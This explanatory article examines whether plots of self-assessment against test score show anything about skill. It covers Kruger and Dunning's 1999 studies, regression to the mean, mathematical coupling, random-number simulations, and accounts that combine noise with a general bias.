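# Can a plot of self-assessment against test score show anything about skill?

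## How the self-assessment plot is made

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that, on many tests, the people with the lowest scores overestimate their performance the most. It is named after David Dunning and Justin Kruger, the Cornell psychologists who published *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). Researchers have since reported it among medical residents, gun owners, tournament chess players and beginning pilots, according to Dunning's *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). Much of the evidence comes from plots of self-assessment against test score, which are still the most common way to test for the effect, according to *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024). Psychologists and statisticians disagree about what these plots can show, and much of their disagreement comes from how researchers draw them.

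### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies, all on Cornell undergraduates who earned extra credit by taking part. In the first, on humour, 65 students rated 30 jokes from 1 (not at all funny) to 11 (very funny). To get a standard of correctness, Kruger and Dunning wrote to professional comedians. Eight sent in ratings, but Kruger and Dunning dropped one whose ratings did not agree with the others'. Each student's score was the correlation between the student's ratings and those of the other seven comedians. The students then compared their own "ability to recognize what's funny" with that of the average Cornell student, on a percentile scale that ran from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (exactly average) to 99 (the very top). Someone at the 62nd percentile has done better than 62 percent of the group.

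Kruger and Dunning next tested logic, where answers are right or wrong, partly because it is debatable whether a student who disagrees with seven comedians lacks a skill. Forty-five students from one introductory psychology course took a 20-question test drawn from a preparation guide for the American law school admission test. Afterwards, they estimated how their general logical reasoning ability compared with that of their classmates, how their test score would compare, and how many questions they had answered correctly. They gave the first two estimates as percentiles and the third as a number out of 20.

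In the third study, 84 students answered the same three questions after a grammar test of 20 sentences. Each sentence had an underlined part that was either correct or needed one of four rewordings. In the fourth, 140 students solved ten card puzzles called Wason selection tasks. In each puzzle, the student is given four cards and a rule about what is on their two sides, and has to decide which cards to turn over to check the rule. Both studies had a second stage, in which students graded their peers or received training. Kruger and Dunning designed these second stages to test their explanation of the results.

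### From scores to two lines

To draw the plot for the logic study, a researcher marks each student's test out of 20 and converts the scores to percentile ranks within the class. The researcher then sorts the students by score and divides them into quarters, from lowest to highest. For each quarter, the researcher averages the students' actual percentile ranks and, separately, the percentiles they guessed. The plot has the quarters on the horizontal axis and percentiles on the vertical axis, with one line joining the actual averages and another joining the guessed ones.

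The line of actual ranks climbs steeply, while the line of self-estimates is nearly flat. For the question about the test score, the self-estimates rise only from 62 in the bottom quarter to 68 in the top quarter. The line is this flat because the students' guesses had little to do with their scores. In this class, the correlations between the test score and the three self-estimates ran from .05 to .19. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation. With 45 students, none of these correlations differed reliably from zero.

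The vertical distance between the lines is the gap, meaning self-estimate minus test score, so that a positive gap is overestimation. These are the figures that Kruger and Dunning gave for the two ends of each plot (for the top quarter in humour they reported only that it underestimated itself):

| Test | Group | Actual percentile | Self-estimate: ability | Self-estimate: test score | Questions right: guessed / actual |
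|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | bottom, 16 of 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | not asked |
| Logic | bottom, 11 of 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 14.2 / 9.6 |
| Logic | top, 13 of 45 | 86 | 74 | 68 | 14.0 / 16.9 |
| Grammar | bottom, 17 of 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 12.9 / 9.2 |
| Grammar | top, 19 of 84 | 89 | 72 | 70 | 16.9 / 16.4 |
| Card puzzles | bottom, 37 of 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 5.5 / 0.3 |
| Card puzzles | top, 28 of 140 | 90 | 76 | 79 | just under 9 / 10 |

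The researcher uses the test score twice in this plot, first to sort students into quarters and then to calculate the gap by subtracting the score from each student's self-estimate. A plot of the gap against the score used to calculate it is a shared-axis plot. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, call this practice "double dipping", and some critics have produced much the same plot from random numbers.

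Percentile ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100 in any group. When the vertical axis shows percentiles, the bottom quarter must therefore average about 12.5, the next 37.5, and so on, whatever the test was and however well the class did. Blair Fix points this out on the blog Economics from the Top Down (2022), as does the mathematics professor Eric Gaze in Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn’t What You Think It Is*.

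The 1999 figures fit them very closely. The groups were not exact quarters, presumably because students with tied scores had to stay together. The bottom group held 20 percent of the class in the grammar study and 26 percent in the card study. Halving those numbers gives the 10th and 13th percentiles, which are exactly the "actual" results in the table. The top groups work the same way, counting down from 100, so anyone who knows the group sizes can draw the line of actual performance without seeing any test answers.

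Raw marks don't have this problem, because the number of questions the bottom quarter will get right isn't fixed in advance. In the logic study, the 11 lowest scorers got 9.6 questions right on average but believed they had got 14.2, an overestimate of 4.6 questions, or 23 points on a scale of 100. On the percentile scale, the same students were off by 50 points.

Some of the difference comes from how people compare themselves with others. On average, the students guessed their marks at 13.3, close to the true average of 12.9. But they placed their test scores at the 61st percentile on average, when the true average has to be 50. This is the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above the middle of their group. Gaze concludes that the comparison with peers "grossly exaggerates" the error of the bottom quarter. He has a point, but 4.6 questions out of 20 is still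 a large error, and in the card study the lowest scorers solved almost none of the problems but thought they had solved more than half. The bottom quarter overestimated their raw marks in all three studies where Kruger and Dunning asked for them. The underestimation at the top is less consistent, since the best grammar students guessed half a question too high.

Anyone who reads about the logic study second-hand will meet two different figures for what its bottom quarter believed. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, report that these students ranked themselves at the 68th percentile. The essay in Scientific American has the 62nd. Both numbers are in the original paper, and they answer different questions: 68 was the students' rating of their general logical reasoning ability, and 62 their rating of their score on the test they had just taken. (The essay mentions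 only two of the three questions and leaves out the one on ability.)

The abstract of the 1999 paper adds to the confusion by giving the 62nd percentile as the low scorers' self-estimate across the studies. The bottom quarter in this study also put its test score at the 62nd percentile, but the match looks like a coincidence, since 62 is the average of the four ability ratings (58, 68, 67 and 55). The top quarter put its test score at the 68th percentile, which is where the bottom quarter put its ability, so a reader who mixes up the two questions could conclude that the best and worst students rated themselves the same. The best students placed themselves six points higher on each question.

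Guessing how well you did on one test is different from guessing your general ability, but Kruger and Dunning compared both guesses with the same line of test scores.

### Skill, score and luck

Kruger and Dunning call the students in the bottom quarter "incompetent", meaning less competent than their peers. The word describes skill, but their evidence for it was a test score.

Skill is the lasting competence that a test-maker wants to measure. No single score reveals it exactly, but test theory has a way of pinning it down, under the name of "true score": Carnegie Foundation's *A Little Test Theory* defines this as the average a person would obtain over a very large number of equivalent tests. Nobody sits that many tests, so the definition is hypothetical. Another test of the same kind with different questions is a parallel test. Luck is everything besides skill that moves a score on one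 occasion, such as a good guess, a bad night's sleep or a run of questions that happens to suit. The technical term for it is measurement error. In symbols,

test score = skill + luck
gap = self-estimate − test score

Reliability is the degree to which scores are free of luck. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) describes it as the consistency of scores across occasions, editions of a test and raters. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026) uses the word for a family of such measures. Only one of them, the reliability coefficient, matters for the argument over the plot. It is the share of the variation in scores that is due to lasting differences between people rather than luck.

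Suppose eight people take a 20-question test. Two of them have each level of skill, and of each pair one is lucky by two questions and the other unlucky by two. Suppose also that all eight know their own skill perfectly and give it as their self-estimate. Here they are in order of test score:

| Person | Skill | Luck | Test score | Self-estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | −2 | 7 | 9 | +2 |
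| Ben | 11 | −2 | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| Cal | 9 | +2 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Dee | 13 | −2 | 11 | 13 | +2 |
| Eve | 11 | +2 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| Fay | 15 | −2 | 13 | 15 | +2 |
| Gus | 13 | +2 | 15 | 13 | −2 |
| Hal | 15 | +2 | 17 | 15 | −2 |

The average score is 12. The variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from 12, is 9. Skill contributes 5 of this and luck contributes 4, so the reliability is 5/9, or about 0.56.

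Everyone now takes a parallel test. Ana and Ben, the bottom quarter, averaged 8 the first time. We have no reason to expect their bad luck to repeat, so the best forecast for each of them is their skill, which averages 10. Gus and Hal, who averaged 16, should drop to about 14. These changes are expected even though nobody's skill has changed. This is regression toward the mean, the tendency of people who are extreme on one measure to be less extreme on another that is imperfectly correlated with it.

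Regression to the mean can also occur between two different kinds of measurement. McIntosh and Della Sala give the example of height and weight. The 25 shortest people in a hundred will not also be the 25 lightest, so as a group they rank higher for weight than for height. It would be a mistake to look for a cause that makes short people heavy.

Self-estimates and test scores are also imperfectly correlated. If we sort the eight people by score, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by two questions and the top quarter underestimates itself by two, although all eight know their own skill exactly. As the table shows, bad luck lowers a score and raises the gap by the same amount, because the gap is the self-estimate minus the score. McIntosh and colleagues describe this mechanism in the original studies.

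The example doesn't show how much of the Cornell result this effect explains. Its gaps are equal at the two ends, while those of the Cornell students were mostly unequal. Students who have just taken a test may also have noticed some of their bad luck, in which case they would guess lower and the gap would shrink.

### The pattern and the explanation

People use the name "Dunning–Kruger effect" for two claims that need separate evidence. The Dunning–Kruger pattern is the observation that the gap is largest among low scorers, whatever its cause. Kruger and Dunning proposed the dual-burden account to explain this pattern. It holds that people who lack a skill also lack the metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking) to see that they lack it. For example, you need the same grammar rules to write a correct sentence and to notice an incorrect one, so a person who doesn't know the rules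 makes mistakes and misses them when rereading.

One can accept the pattern and reject Kruger and Dunning's explanation of it. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, conclude that the effect exists but that Kruger and Dunning did not explain it correctly. Dunning writes that the pattern remains "regardless of what may be producing it" and that the dispute is over its cause. Yet he opens the same article by describing the effect as a lack of the expertise that people need to recognise their lack of expertise, which is an explanation of the pattern. When the same name is used for both, it is easy to count every new plot with a wide gap on the left as support for the dual-burden explanation.

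In discussing their first study, Kruger and Dunning granted that regression to the mean "virtually guarantees" that the self-estimates of very low scorers will be less extreme than their scores. They still believed the effect they had found was mostly psychological.

The plot groups people by score, but the claim that made it famous is about unskilled people. In the example, Cal is no more skilled than Ana but lands in the second quarter, and Fay is as skilled as Hal but misses the top quarter. On a real test we see only the scores, not the separate columns for skill and luck.

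## The view that the shared axis makes the plot empty

Some critics distrust the plot for a more drastic reason than luck, one that would apply even if a test measured skill perfectly. They argue that if random numbers on a shared-axis plot can produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, the pattern has nothing to do with people. The best-known version of this argument is *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, which Blair Fix published on Economics from the Top Down in April 2022. Fix drew on earlier work by the geologist Edward Nuhfer, Eric Gaze and their colleagues.

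### The score on both sides

If x is the test score and y is the self-estimate, the gap between them is y − x. Following the gap from low scorers to high scorers means comparing y − x with x. A higher x makes y − x smaller, so we should expect some downward slope before we know anything about the self-estimates.

Fix illustrates this with an invented study of 1,000 people. The researchers plot each person's self-estimate against the test score and see no pattern. Then a colleague suggests subtracting the score from the self-estimate, and plotting this difference against the score gives a tight downward band. Low scorers now seem very overconfident and high scorers too modest. When the researchers draw the quarter-by-quarter chart, their effect is even bigger than the one from Cornell. The team's data curator then admits losing the real results and filling the file with random numbers.

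The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when they have no linear relation. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. So

Cov(x, y − x) = Cov(x, y) − Cov(x, x) = Cov(x, y) − Var(x)

If guesses and scores are unrelated, Cov(x, y) is zero. What remains is −Var(x), which is negative as long as people's scores differ at all. To turn this into a correlation, we divide by the standard deviations of x and of y − x (a standard deviation is the square root of a variance). Suppose x and y have the same variance, V. Because they are unrelated, the variance of y − x is V + V = 2V, and

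correlation of x with y − x = −V / (√V × √(2V)) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

This is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, even though it comes from two columns of unrelated numbers. *Recovery after stroke*, an article on a similar problem in medicine, gives a general formula for unequal variances. By that formula, unrelated guesses half as spread out as the scores give an even stronger correlation of −0.89.

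The correlation also can't show whether anyone overestimates themselves. Subtracting 40 points from every guess leaves it unchanged, although most people in the data may then be underestimating themselves. A commenter made this point in Daily Nous' *Dunning-Kruger Discussion*, a debate among philosophers about Fix's post.

### The random-number studies

Gaze and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, described in the Scientific American essay, giving each of 1,154 fictional people a random test score and a random self-ranking from 1 to 100. They then sorted the people into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done. The bottom quarter of any group has an average percentile rank of 12.5, but the simulated bottom quarter's random self-rankings average about 50. It therefore "overestimates" itself by 37.5 percentile points, "without any humans involved", as Gaze puts it. By the same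 arithmetic, the top quarter underestimates itself by 37.5 points, and the two middle quarters are off by 12.5 each.

The number 1,154 matches the number of real participants in *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (2016), by Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues, including Gaze. The researchers had each participant's test score and self-rating in science literacy. They treated such data as a mixture of random noise and signal, meaning what people really know about their competence. They used random numbers to test which of the usual graphs can make noise look like a finding. Scatterplots of y − x against x did so, as did column charts of the gap by quarter and line charts like the one from Cornell. Plain scatterplots of y against x, with one point per person and a fitted line, were among the least misleading.

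In McGill's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real*, the article that alerted Fix to the problem, Jonathan Jarry drew from this work the general principle that for a psychological effect to be real, "it cannot be rigorously replicated using random noise". Jarry gives the example of a human tendency to call heads on a coin flip, which would show up in a comparison with a computer that calls at random. In the Dunning–Kruger case, the computer's plot looks like the humans' plot. The psychologist Patrick McKnight, who had been teaching the effect to students, reran the simulation for Jarry with different software and became convinced that the effect was an artefact.

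Nuhfer still holds this position. In *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) compared 11,229 real test scores and self-ratings with 11,229 responses simulated as random guesses. They concluded that the effect is better explained as "an illusion produced by probability" than as a description of how people judge themselves.

### An old problem with another name

Fix uses "autocorrelation" to mean the correlation of a variable with itself. Statisticians normally use the word for the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, such as today's temperature with yesterday's, and the Cornell data are not a time series.

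The standard term is mathematical coupling, which Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, use for cases where one variable is arithmetically a component of the other. They credit the term to a 1981 paper by Archie and trace the observation behind it to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1897. Pearson worked with ratios. If x, y and z are uncorrelated random variables with the same relative spread, x/z and y/z correlate at about 0.5 because they share a denominator. Pearson called this spurious correlation and wanted researchers to state how much of it their results contained.

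More than a century later, people still disagree about what makes such a correlation spurious. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, an article on the same problem in clinical data, calls the explanations in the literature "ambiguous and diverse" and says the most common one is an example with random variables. Fix also argues from such an example. It proves that the correlation can arise when x and y are unrelated. Whether the correlation is then misleading in a particular case depends on what it would mean there for x and y to be unrelated.

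### People with no idea how they did

Daniel Anderson replied to Fix in a 2022 blog post, objecting that unrelated numbers are not a neutral starting point. If self-assessment had no relation to test score, the worst student in the class would be as likely as the best to claim the 90th percentile. Fix says the random data are crafted so that they don't contain a Dunning–Kruger effect, but people who answered like this would have no idea how they had done, so the worst of them really would overestimate themselves and the best really would underestimate themselves.

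One of the Daily Nous commenters reached the same conclusion by a different argument. The pattern would vanish if everyone's estimate matched their score, whereas a pure artefact should appear whatever people believed. The commenter writes that it would be "an interesting empirical discovery" if people's estimates were unrelated to their skill, since it could have turned out otherwise.

Jarry's coin example fails for the same reason. Nobody can know how a fair coin will land, so we should expect an unbiased person's calls to be random. But a student who has spent half an hour on logic questions can know something about how it went, so if the student's guess is no better than a random number, we learn something about the student.

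The guesses of the Cornell logic students were not far from this, so it's no surprise that random numbers give a similar plot.

### The slope survives the subtraction

Some algebra shows what the subtraction does to the data. Draw the best straight line through a scatterplot of self-estimates against scores:

y = a + bx + e

Here a is the height at which the line starts, b is its slope, and e is how far each person's guess lies from the line. Now subtract x from both sides:

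y − x = a + (b − 1)x + e

Subtracting score from guess changes the slope from b to b − 1 and leaves the intercept and residuals the same. If guesses rise by 0.6 of a point for each extra point of score, the gap between guess and score falls by 0.4 of a point. Anyone who knows one slope can get the other by adding or subtracting 1, so the subtraction preserves the information about how guesses relate to scores.

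The table below shows what this means for each quarter of a plot, in percentiles. It assumes that guesses average 50 and, for the last column, that they are also as spread out as the scores.

| What people know about their score | Slope of guesses (b) | Average guess, bottom quarter | Gap, bottom quarter | Gap, top quarter | Slope of gap (b − 1) | Correlation of gap with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
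| Everything | 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none, as the gap never varies |
| Something | 0.6 | 27.5 | +15 | −15 | −0.4 | −0.45 |
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | +37.5 | −37.5 | −1 | −0.71 |

The bottom row shows Gaze's simulation. Perfect self-knowledge gives a flat gap between self-assessment and test score, but the gap would also be flat if everyone overrated themselves by the same amount.

We can run the same check on the real figures from Cornell. Between the bottom and top groups of the logic class, actual rank rose by 74 points (from 12 to 86) and the average guess about the test score rose by 6 (from 62 to 68), a slope of about 0.08. The gap fell from +50 to −18, a slope of −0.92, or 0.08 − 1. The guess slope was 0.11 for the grammar test and 0.34 for the card puzzles. These figures are rough because they come from small classes and use only the two end groups. But random numbers would give a slope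 near 0 each time, and the card-puzzle students, at least, seem better informed than that. We couldn't see this difference in the plot if it were empty.

Stroke researchers have had the same dispute. Doctors score a patient's movement soon after a stroke (x) and again some months later (y), and call the difference, y − x, recovery. Patients who start with lower scores tend to recover more points, but critics have used simulations much like Fix's to dismiss this pattern as mathematical coupling. In *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) use the algebra above to reply that, as long as the measurements contain no error, coupling is only a matter of notation, because any correlation can be written in coupled or uncoupled form.

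They also reverse the critics' simulation. In a version applied to self-assessment, 1,000 invented people get random scores, and each person's self-estimate is their score plus a random error unrelated to it. This time the gap is unrelated to the score, but the self-estimate correlates with it, at +0.71 if the errors are as spread out as the scores. The score is again part of both variables, so by Fix's reasoning this correlation should be an artefact as well. (Fix's own introductory example of autocorrelation has the same form, with a variable z, defined as x + y, that correlates with x.) Yet these people do know roughly how they did, so it would be odd to say that the correlation has nothing to do with them.

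In the follow-up paper, *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (2017), Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues write that sorting pairs of measurements by one member of the pair "invariably" produces the X-shaped pattern of crossing lines. This example also counts against that claim. If we sort these 1,000 people by score, the errors average out within each quarter, so the line of self-estimates lies on top of the line of scores, provided the scale leaves room for errors at both ends.

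### What Nuhfer and Gaze found in real people

Neither Nuhfer nor Gaze thinks that people guess at random. Nuhfer and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that self-assessment is mostly noise, and Gaze ends his Scientific American essay by crediting people with "an innate ability to gauge their competence". The 1,154 fictional participants are a poor model of the 1,154 real ones, whose self-ratings correlated with test scores at .60.

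The 2017 paper plots the real data in the Cornell style, next to a similar plot from a chemistry course. According to the caption, the steep lines of self-estimates are evidence of a strong signal in both datasets. That reading is sensible, but it means the plot does carry information about how well people know their own performance.

Their case is better understood as a warning that real self-assessment data mix knowledge with noise. Noise can produce the pattern that a psychologist expects to find, so nobody can tell from the pattern alone how much of it is psychological. This claim is more modest than Fix's and easier to defend.

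### Where coupling does mislead

Fix relies on the rule that two sets of data must be measured independently before anyone correlates them. The Cornell studies followed this rule in one sense, since the students guessed without being told their marks. But the gap between guess and score is not a separate measurement, because it is calculated by subtracting the score, so any luck in the score appears in the gap with the sign reversed.

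Chong and colleagues accept that this kind of coupling is a real problem, though they expect it to be negligible for most stroke data. Its size depends on the test's reliability. Fontanari and Santos consider measurements taken before and after a treatment that works equally well for everyone. The measured change still slopes downward against the measured starting value, with an expected slope equal to the reliability minus 1. The same happens with the eight people from Ana to Hal, who know their own skill perfectly. Their test has a reliability of 5/9, so their gap falls by 4/9 of a question for each extra question they get right.

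A b below 1 can therefore come from ignorance, from an unreliable test or from both. A significant negative correlation between gap and score shows only that b is below 1, which luck in the test would cause anyway. If people knew nothing about their own skill, we should expect a negative correlation, not zero. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, another paper in the stroke debate, gives −0.71 as the appropriate null value when the two original measurements are uncorrelated.

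Luck also explains a result that troubled McKnight. In McKnight's simulation, the pattern became more visible as measurement error increased, whereas error normally makes a real effect harder to see. On this plot, a weak relation between guess and score appears as a large gap at the bottom, so error that weakens the relation makes the pattern more visible. But it matters which measurement contains the error. Jarry suggests that unreliable self-assessments explain a good part of the effect. However, random error in the guesses mostly averages out within each quarter, so it barely moves the line of self-estimates unless people reach the ends of the scale. Error in the test score doesn't average out, because the researcher has used that score to sort people.

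Researchers still use this subtraction despite the criticism. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) defines a language model's overconfidence as its perceived performance minus its actual performance, then compares the result with actual performance.

### The same insight at every score

Fix is wrong that the plot has nothing to do with people, but the random numbers do undermine Kruger and Dunning's use of it. The dual-burden account requires that low scorers have less insight than high scorers, and a downward slope cannot establish that they do.

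In Gaze's simulation, all 1,154 people know equally little about their scores. The bottom quarter is off by 37.5 points on average and the second quarter by only 12.5, because the second quarter's scores lie closer to the average guess. In the "something" row of the table, people are better informed, and they all start from 50 and move six-tenths of the way toward their true rank. The bottom quarter still overestimates itself by 15 points, although it has as much insight as everyone else. The average gap in a quarter is therefore a poor measure of how well the people in it know themselves.

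Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect can reply that the real plots are lopsided. Random numbers give equal and opposite errors at the two ends, while the Cornell logic students misjudged themselves by much more at the bottom than at the top. Joe Rachiele cited this in the Daily Nous discussion as a reason not to conclude too much from simulations. But Rachiele also noted that the better-than-average effect would make the plots lopsided in this way, and that effect need not be stronger among low scorers.

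A real difference in insight might instead appear in the scatter of individual guesses. Two quarters can have the same average gap even if people in one guess close to their scores and people in the other guess far above or below theirs. This scatter is e in the equation, and it disappears when a researcher averages each quarter. Nuhfer and colleagues list this as one of their complaints about the plot, and the algebra supports it.

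## The view that the pattern is regression plus a general bias

Many critics of Kruger and Dunning accept that the gaps are real. In a study of more than 1,100 medical students that Dunning cites, those who got a D+ or lower on their final exam had expected a grade in the B range. They were badly wrong about their exam, and no statistical argument changes that. These critics deny only that low scorers have a special defect. They think that everyone is about equally unsure of how they did, that most people also rate themselves a bit too highly, and that these two facts are enough to produce the pattern. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, were the first to turn this combination against the dual-burden account. (Joachim Krueger of Brown University and Justin Kruger are different people.)

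### A weak link between guess and score

In Gaze's simulation, the self-estimates were unrelated to the scores. Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Kristy Bowen had published a fairer simulation in 2002, and Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes it at length. They gave each of 500 imaginary people one random number for what they knew and another for what they said they knew. The two numbers correlated at 0.19, like the highest of the three correlations in the Cornell logic class. They then split the people into quarters of 125 by the first number. The results are in standard units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

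| Quarter | Objective knowledge | Self-reported knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.22 | −0.21 | +1.01 |
| Top | +1.36 | +0.27 | −1.09 |

Both gaps are highly significant, meaning that differences this large would turn up less than once in a thousand tries if the true gap were zero. As in Gaze's simulation, nobody has less insight than anyone else, and the average self-report at both ends is roughly 0.19 times the average score. But a psychologist who got these numbers from real students could have reported strong overestimation at the bottom and strong underestimation at the top.

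Ackerman and colleagues also compared self-ratings with objective tests for 228 real adults aged 21 to 62. The two correlated more strongly than in the simulation, and the researchers concluded that people have "generally accurate and differentiated views of their relative standing". But a stronger correlation shrinks the gap between self-ratings and scores without removing it.

### Adding the bias

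The simulated gaps at the two ends are nearly equal, while the Cornell plots are mostly lopsided. To explain the lopsidedness, the critics need the better-than-average effect. Magnus and Peresetsky cite classic surveys in which 42 percent of engineers thought their work ranked in the top 5 percent among their peers, and 94 percent of college professors thought they performed above average.

McIntosh and Della Sala explain how regression and a general bias together make the plot lopsided. Self-estimates regress toward the average self-estimate. If that average is high, the top quarter's guesses end up near their actual scores and the bottom quarter's far above theirs.

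In symbols, let x be the test score and y the self-estimate, both in standard units, and let r be the correlation between them. If everyone also adds the same bias, then on average

y = rx + bias
gap = y − x = (r − 1)x + bias

Suppose that r is 0.3 and the bias is 0.4. The lowest quarter of a bell curve averages −1.27, so its gap is (−0.7 × −1.27) + 0.4, or about 1.29. Here are all four quarters, with small discrepancies from rounding:

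| Quarter | Test score | Self-estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | +0.02 | +1.29 |
| Second | −0.32 | +0.30 | +0.63 |
| Third | +0.32 | +0.50 | +0.17 |
| Top | +1.27 | +0.78 | −0.49 |

Without the bias, the two ends would each be off by 0.89. The bias adds 0.4 to the error at the bottom and takes 0.4 off the error at the top. This produces the familiar picture, with a larger error at the bottom, even though everyone has the same r and the same bias.

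The self-estimates still rise from each quarter to the next. Low scorers think they are much better than they are, but they typically rate themselves lower than high scorers rate themselves. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, stresses this about the original plot because many people believe it shows the incompetent giving themselves higher ratings than the competent give themselves.

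The model also works in percentiles. If the average guess is 65 and guesses rise by 0.3 of a point for each point of actual rank, the bottom quarter should overestimate itself by 41 points and the top quarter should underestimate itself by 11. In the Cornell card-puzzle study, the actual gaps for the question about the test score were 40 and 11. This match shouldn't persuade anyone by itself, because a straight line with an adjustable height and slope can pass through any two points. We could have matched the other Cornell studies just as well. To test the account, we need a case where it predicts something that the dual-burden account doesn't.

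### Hard tasks reverse the pattern

Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found such a case in 2006. On their "noise plus bias" account, everyone guesses with the same random error and the same bias, but the bias depends on the task. People think they are doing better than others when a task feels easy and worse when it feels hard, even though the others are finding it hard too. So the bias should turn negative on a hard task. If we change it from +0.4 to −0.4 in the model, the top quarter becomes the worst at judging its rank, underestimating itself by 1.29, while the bottom quarter overestimates itself by only 0.49.

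Burson and colleagues gave people easy and hard tasks in three studies, mostly with trivia questions. In one study they made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers. According to McIntosh and Della Sala's summary, people generally rated themselves pessimistically on the hard quiz, so the worst performers were fairly accurate and the best performers greatly underestimated themselves. Making the quiz harder is unlikely to have caused the skilled people to lose insight into their own ability.

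In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) accepts that the data largely supported this analysis but makes two objections. The first is that trivia is the wrong kind of task. The dual-burden account applies when people reach a wrong answer that seems reasonable to them, as they often do in logic or grammar, but someone who doesn't know a trivia answer may be well aware of not knowing it. The second is that Burson's participants tended to rate themselves below average on every task, even the easy ones, which is unusual in this literature. The first objection is a fair limit on what the studies show about the dual-burden account. The studies still show that a large gap at one end of the plot can appear or disappear depending on the difficulty of the task.

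Dunning's second objection is that low scorers also overestimate their raw marks. He argues that if the errors came from comparing oneself with others, people should judge their raw marks correctly. I think at most half of this prediction follows from the model. The bias may come from the comparison with others, but a weak correlation between guess and score produces gaps on any scale.

The Cornell logic class fits this view. Its students' guesses of their raw marks had hardly any overall bias, and the errors of the lowest and highest scorers were 4.6 and 2.9 questions, much less lopsided than the 50 and 18 points on the percentile scale.

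The grammar class fits the model less well. Its bottom and top groups both guessed too high, so the model needs a positive bias on raw marks for this class. One can be added, but choosing a new bias for each test after seeing the results explains very little. The model is most convincing when something known in advance, such as the difficulty of the task, sets the bias.

The difficulty of a test can push people's estimates of their score and their rank in opposite directions. In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overestimation, such as believing that you got five quiz questions right when you got three, from believing that you are better than others. According to *Overconfidence in absolute and relative performance*, earlier studies found that people overestimate their results on hard tasks but place themselves too low among their peers, and do the reverse on easy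 tasks.

### Sorting people by their guesses

The shared-axis plot sorts people by test score, but a researcher could just as well sort them by self-estimate. The table shows both sortings for the same imaginary people, with r = 0.3, a bias of 0.4 and self-estimates as spread out as the scores.

| Sorted by | Quarter | Self-estimate | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | lowest | +0.02 | −1.27 | +1.29 |
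| Test score | highest | +0.78 | +1.27 | −0.49 |
| Self-estimate | lowest | −0.87 | −0.38 | −0.49 |
| Self-estimate | highest | +1.67 | +0.38 | +1.29 |

In the lower half of the table, the people who rate themselves lowest underestimate their performance, and those who rate themselves highest overestimate it by 1.29. A psychologist who saw only these two rows might look for whatever makes confident people miss their faults, while one who saw only the upper two rows, which come from the same data, would look for a defect in low scorers.

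*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) addresses a similar puzzle in research on probability judgments. Studies that sorted judgments by the true probability found people underconfident, while studies that sorted them by the stated probability found people overconfident. Random error in the judgments can produce both results.

In *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends the second way of sorting. He writes that anyone evaluating a prediction should plot the actual result against the predicted one, not the other way round. A forecaster knows the forecast but not the outcome, so it is fair to ask whether it rains on 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast of rain. In the same way, we can ask whether students who expect 60 marks get 60 on average. If average scores match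 expectations at every mark, the line on Gelman's plot has a slope of 1. The same students would still produce a slope below 1 on the usual plot, because students can't foresee everything that affects their scores.

### Why a sensible guess lies near the middle

Even large random errors in people's self-estimates average out. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people whose self-estimates were their true skill plus a random error twice as large as the differences in skill, and the average self-estimate still followed skill almost exactly. But those self-estimates were far more spread out than skill. If noisy self-estimates are no more spread out than the scores, as in Ackerman's simulation, something must be pulling them toward the middle.

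The limits of the scale can produce part of this pattern. A student heading for 98 marks out of 100 can guess at most two marks too high, but can guess much further below the grade. Magnus and Peresetsky built a model on this idea, using data from 665 students in Moscow who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam. A prediction within three marks of the grade earned a bonus mark. The model assumes that each student's prediction, once adjusted for the year's average error, is the grade plus random error, except where the limits of the scale restrict it. Magnus and Peresetsky say that the model fits the data so well that no psychological explanation is necessary.

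That claim is too strong. Their first method of fitting the model puts the typical error at about 13 marks, but the resulting curve misses the data at high grades, where there were few students. Their second method fits the data closely throughout, but only with a typical error of about 30 marks. The average grade was 40, and errors of 13 marks would almost never take a student at that level to either end of the scale. The limits of the scale matter for very high and very low scorers but can't explain why the line is nearly flat all the way across.

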